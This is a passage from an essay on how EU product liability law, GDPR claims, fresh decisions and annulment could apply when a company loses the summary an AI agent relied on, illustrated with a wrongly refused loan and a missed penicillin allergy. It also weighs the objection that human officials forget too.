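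### What the new EU liability rules add

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) uses presumptions more freely. It makes manufacturers liable, regardless of fault, for damage from defective products, which now explicitly include software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, and member states have until December 9, 2026, to adopt it into national law. Older products stay under the old directive unless someone substantially modifies them.

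The loan applicant almost certainly can't use the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It compensates for death, injury, damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under its preamble, purely economic loss and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves, and a refused loan is normally an economic loss.

Its rules would matter in a case like the one Zerhoudi and colleagues imagine, in which a summary drops a patient's penicillin allergy and the agent recommends amoxicillin. Suppose the patient takes the drug, has a severe reaction and sues the company that makes the agent. She must first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, which her medical file and the prescription should do. The court must then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can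 also require the company to compile new documents from existing evidence and present them understandably, while protecting trade secrets.

If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes that the defect caused the reaction if such a defect typically causes this kind of harm. The company can try to rebut both presumptions, for example by showing that a doctor had seen the allergy and prescribed the drug anyway.

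The position is less clear if the company has deleted the summary. The duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so the company could argue that it hasn't failed to disclose anything. The patient would have two other routes. First, according to the preamble, a product that lacks the means of logging required by law counts as breaching mandatory safety requirements, which also leads to a presumption of defect. The AI Act's logging duties could be such a requirement once they apply. Second, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. According to the preamble, she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

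So the directive is stricter with a company that hides a record than with one that never kept it. It also gives companies a reason to keep records for a long time. A patient has three years to sue from when she learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and generally no more than ten years from when the product reached the market. Logs kept for only six months would be of little use to a company trying to rebut a presumption in year four.

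### Deciding afresh, and when that comes too late

Deciding afresh avoids the question of what the lost summary contained. An employee reads the payslip and contract and approves the loan. This works even if the lender has deleted its whole file, as long as the applicant can send the documents again. The employee should read the originals, not another summary, and ideally shouldn't see the old refusal before deciding.

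The lender also has to choose which day's facts to use. If the client cancelled the retainer two months after the refusal, the applicant qualified on day 9 but doesn't now. The lender can reasonably refuse a new loan to someone who may not be able to repay it. It should still acknowledge that the first refusal was wrong, because the applicant may have lost money in those two months.

The main weakness of a fresh decision is that it can come too late. Suppose a woman is refused a loan for a particular flat, and the seller finds another buyer three weeks later. An approval in month three doesn't get her the flat. An applicant for a job or a university place has the same problem once someone else has taken it.

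She then needs compensation, and to get it she usually has to prove why things went wrong. The GDPR allows people to claim for damage caused by a breach of its rules, and the product liability directive does not affect that right. If she borrowed elsewhere and paid 1,200 more in interest, her loss is easy to calculate. But she would also have to show that the lender broke the law and that the breach caused the extra cost, and the missing summary could be central to proving both. Presumptions are therefore most valuable in cases like hers, where a fresh decision is least useful.

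A lender could prevent some of these losses by holding the original interest rate open while it reviews a complaint, or by promising a decision within a few days when an applicant shows she has a deadline.

The effect of annulling the decision depends on what the decision did. If an agent cut someone's home-care hours, annulment restores the hours while the authority decides again. If it refused a loan, annulment reopens the application, but the applicant still has no money and needs a new decision. Annulling every decision that lacks a record would also cancel approvals, which could be disastrous for borrowers who had already spent the money.

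The table below applies each option to three versions of the loan case. In the second, a loan officer promised the applicant by phone that she could send more evidence, and the lender has lost his note of the call.

| | She still has the contract | The note of a promise is gone | The flat has gone to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the refusal stand | The mistake remains | The promise has no effect | She bears the loss |
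| Presume against the lender | Adds little to the contract | The lender must disprove the promise | Helps her claim compensation |
| Decide afresh | She gets the loan | She can send the evidence now | Too late for the flat |
| Annul | Reopens the application | Reopens the application | No help by itself |

When the record is lost, the normal response should probably be a fresh decision on the full file, because only that corrects the result without anyone guessing what the lost text said. It should be available whether or not the lender was at fault for the loss. Presumptions can then deal with promises, instructions and compensation, and they should be stronger when the lender deleted something after a complaint. Annulment is best kept for decisions that take something away and cases where an organization kept no usable records for anyone.

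None of this helps other people with retainers who never complained, so a regulator should also ask what the lender has done about the summarizer.

### Human officials also forget

One could object that this holds agents to a standard nobody applies to people. Loan officers skim files, work from their own notes and forget phone calls. Courts have long accepted that officials may base decisions on summaries written by their staff. A refusal doesn't become void when the loan officer forgets the reason for it.

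The objection is partly right. If a clerk never wrote down a call, there is no reason to presume more against the lender when an agent made the decision than when a person did. Very strict rules could also push lenders back to human staff who keep worse records. And it would be unreasonable to demand a complete account of why the model produced a refusal, since no official can fully explain their own decisions either.

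The summary is a written document that the lender's software produced, sent to the model and could have saved, so it is a poor match for human memory. A closer comparison is a loan officer who has an assistant write a one-page memo on each applicant, decides from the memo and then shreds it. Most people would find that strange and want to know why she hadn't put the memo in the file.

Forgetful loan officers each make different mistakes, but a single summarizing instruction that tends to reduce retainers to "irregular" income can repeat that mistake in every branch of the bank. An officer who sees the contract again may also remember that she doubted the signature, which gives the applicant something to answer. The agent can't recall its doubts this way, so the saved text has to record them.
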